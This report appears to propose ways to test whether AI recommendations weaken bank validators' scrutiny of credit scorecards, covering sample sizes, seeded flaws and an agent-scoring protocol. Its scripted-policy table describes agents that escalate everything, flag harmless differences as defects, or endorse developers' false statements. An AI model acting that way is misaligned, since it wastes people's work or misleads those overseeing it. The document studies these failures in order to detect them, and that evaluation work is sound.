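Suppose unaided validators catch 60% of a set of flaws that the AI misses, and the bank wants to know whether the recommendation has cut this to 40%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of flaws in each group is

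n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.40, this gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95. The number depends heavily on the size of the drop.

| Detection falls from 60% to | Flaws needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 385 |
| 40% | About 95 |
| 20% | About 20 |

The quality unit in Houston aims for tests equal to 5% of monthly casework. A bank that did the same would seed 25 files among its 500 annual submissions, which would take 1,000 validator hours a year. If the AI missed every seeded flaw, the bank would need almost eight years to collect 95 in each group, but it could detect a collapse to 20% in less than two. A hold-out alone would take longer. If the bank withheld the recommendation from validators for a tenth of submissions, that group would contain about two AI-missed flaws a year, and the bank would need nearly 50 years to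 collect 95.

Repeating the same flaw is a poor substitute for testing different ones. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of organising AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects and ran each case three times. One arrangement found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, which most researchers would call significant. But runs on the same case tended to succeed or fail together, and when Kwon treated the case as the unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625. Kwon concluded that the study needed 12 to 25 cases, not more runs. Similarly, a bank that showed five flaws to 19 validators each would have 95 reviews but very little evidence about whether validators would catch a sixth flaw. Reviews by the same validator are not fully independent either.

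A clean record also proves less than it seems to. If validators miss a share p of seeded flaws, the chance that they miss none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If validators catch all 12 flaws in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. They would have to catch 299 flaws without a miss to lower that upper bound to 1%.

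### Pooling results across banks

Ten banks that each seeded 25 files a year would have 250 after one year, enough to detect a fall from 60% to 40%. Each bank should randomise its own files, and the analysts should compare files with and without the recommendation within each bank before averaging. Otherwise a bank with unusually good validators and a large hold-out could make the recommendation look harmful.

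Aviation offers a precedent for sharing the test material. Britain's Department for Transport publishes a list of approved libraries of fictional threat images for screening equipment. A similar library of flawed scorecards could use synthetic data, so no bank would have to reveal its models or customers. But validators change jobs and talk to each other, and a published flaw may end up in the training data of the next AI tool. The library would need a steady supply of new flaws, and banks would have to retire each one after a few uses.

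Banks would also have to report every result, including poor ones. The US Congress's auditor, GAO, found that some American airports had not submitted complete threat-image results to the national database. In October 2016 the Transportation Security Administration issued a directive and a handbook on collecting and submitting the data. A bank has more reason than an airport to withhold poor results, because its supervisor might see them. A neutral body that published only combined results would reduce that temptation but not remove it.

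### Crediting an agent only for what it adds

These tests measure validators, but a bank also needs to know what the AI adds beyond ordinary software. Ahmadi Achachlouei's November 2026 paper, the source of the synthetic scorecard used as the running example, proposes a way to find out.

The bank first builds a fixed workflow, without language models, that runs mandatory tests on versioned evidence, and compares it with current practice. This shows how much of any improvement comes from better records and automated tests. The bank then freezes that workflow and compares it with the same workflow plus one task for an AI agent. It credits the agent with a detection only if the agent finds a fault that the workflow did not already report. The agent has no authority to approve a model, and if it fails to record something, the item stays pending instead of being approved.

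Two validators score each output before anyone edits it, without knowing which arrangement produced it. They penalize the agent for reporting harmless differences as defects, for requesting unnecessary work and for endorsing false statements by the developers, even if it challenges the same statement in another paragraph. Missing or invalid outputs count as misses. If a fixed test could have caught something the agent found, the bank creates that test between rounds and credits the agent once for the discovery. The agent must then beat a stronger workflow in the next round.

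The agent also has to save enough time. If C is the fixed cost, N the number of reviews, c the extra cost of each review apart from labour and r the cost of an hour of staff time, the average saving per review must exceed

h* = (C/N + c) / r

With C = $100,000, c = $100 and r = $150, the agent must save more than 67 hours per review if the bank does 10 reviews, 34 hours if it does 20 and 14 hours if it does 50. The saving must be net of the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above the threshold. A bank whose reviews take 40 hours could not break even on 10 of them. This test measures only hours saved, so an agent that found one extra serious flaw but saved no time would fail it. A bank might reasonably add the value of the losses such a flaw would have caused.

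Ahmadi Achachlouei tested the scoring rules on five scripted policies, each reviewing six variants of the scorecard. The four flawed policies tied on simple scores.

| Scripted policy | Cases right | Faults found | What the protocol revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | Found both faults that the workflow had missed |
| Parrot | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | Only repeated the workflow's results |
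| Escalate everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | Took 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flag every difference | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | Reported 9 of 14 harmless differences as defects |
| Trust the developers | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | Endorsed all three false statements |

None of the four flawed policies found anything the workflow had missed. The same author wrote the policies and the rules, and no real AI agent took part, so this result shows only that the scoring can separate known kinds of failure.

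The test material was hard to get right. Earlier versions passed all their own checks but contained nine defects in total. In one case the comparison software never ran the deployed scorecard, so every comparison succeeded. The wording of a file can also reveal the answer. The final checks missed three such clues that the author planted, including a change log that mentioned a "superseded parameter table". Auditors who deliberately insert flaws should have an outsider look for such clues.

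The proposed next step is a pilot in which a real agent handles two variants of each of 12 families of cases, producing 24 outputs. The pilot would fail if, for example, fewer than 20 outputs were complete or the two scorers agreed too little. It could show whether the method is workable, but 12 independent families are far too few to show that the error rate is low.

The protocol scores the agent's work before a human works on it, so it can't show whether validators still challenge the agent. But the same rule would work for validators if a bank credited them only for correct findings that the recommendation did not contain. A validator who signed whatever the tool proposed would then score zero, however good the tool became.

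### The missing experiment on validators

An experiment on bank validators could combine these methods. Its participants should be working validators from many banks, because 20 of the 22 studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* included people without relevant expertise. The organisers would randomly assign the validators to three groups and give every group the same files and automated test results. The first group would get nothing else, the second would also see an approval recommendation from the start, and the third would see the recommendation only after recording a verdict. Benk and Miller used five groups to also separate the effects of explanations, but each extra group would need about 95 more specialists.

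Each validator might review eight shortened files over four days. Six would be sound, one would contain a flaw that the AI flagged and one would contain a flaw that it missed. One in seven of the AI's approvals would be wrong, which is a higher rate than a bank should expect but lower than in most existing experiments. If each validator sees one flaw that the AI missed, the experiment would need about 285 validators. The organisers should use several dozen different flaws, including missing evidence as well as coding errors, and each flaw should appear equally often in every group.

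The main outcome would be the share of flaws missed by the AI that validators raised as findings. The organisers should also record how many of the AI's correct flags the validators upheld, how many sound models they objected to and how long they took. A log of the tests validators ran and the documents they requested would show whether the recommendation had changed what they looked for, which the existing experiments did not measure.

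If validators who saw the recommendation from the start found clearly fewer of the flaws the AI missed than validators who saw only the test results, that would be evidence of erosion, even if they caught more flaws in total, because the gain would come from the AI. If they also objected less often to sound models and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would have become more reluctant to object but no worse at recognising flaws. If the judge-first group did as well as the group with only test results, banks would have a good reason to delay the recommendation.

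A small experiment can easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference would not be enough to count against erosion. The organisers would have to set a tolerable loss in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and show that the true loss was probably smaller. At a detection rate of 60%, a one-sided 5% test would need about 300 validators in each group for an 80% chance of success. Showing that the loss is below 10 points would therefore take about three times as many people as detecting a fall from 60% to 40%.

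Four days are also too short for anyone to lose much skill. To measure skill loss, the organisers would have to retest the same people after a year or two, with new flaws and no recommendation. They would then have to compare those who had used the tool at work with those whose banks had randomly delayed its introduction.
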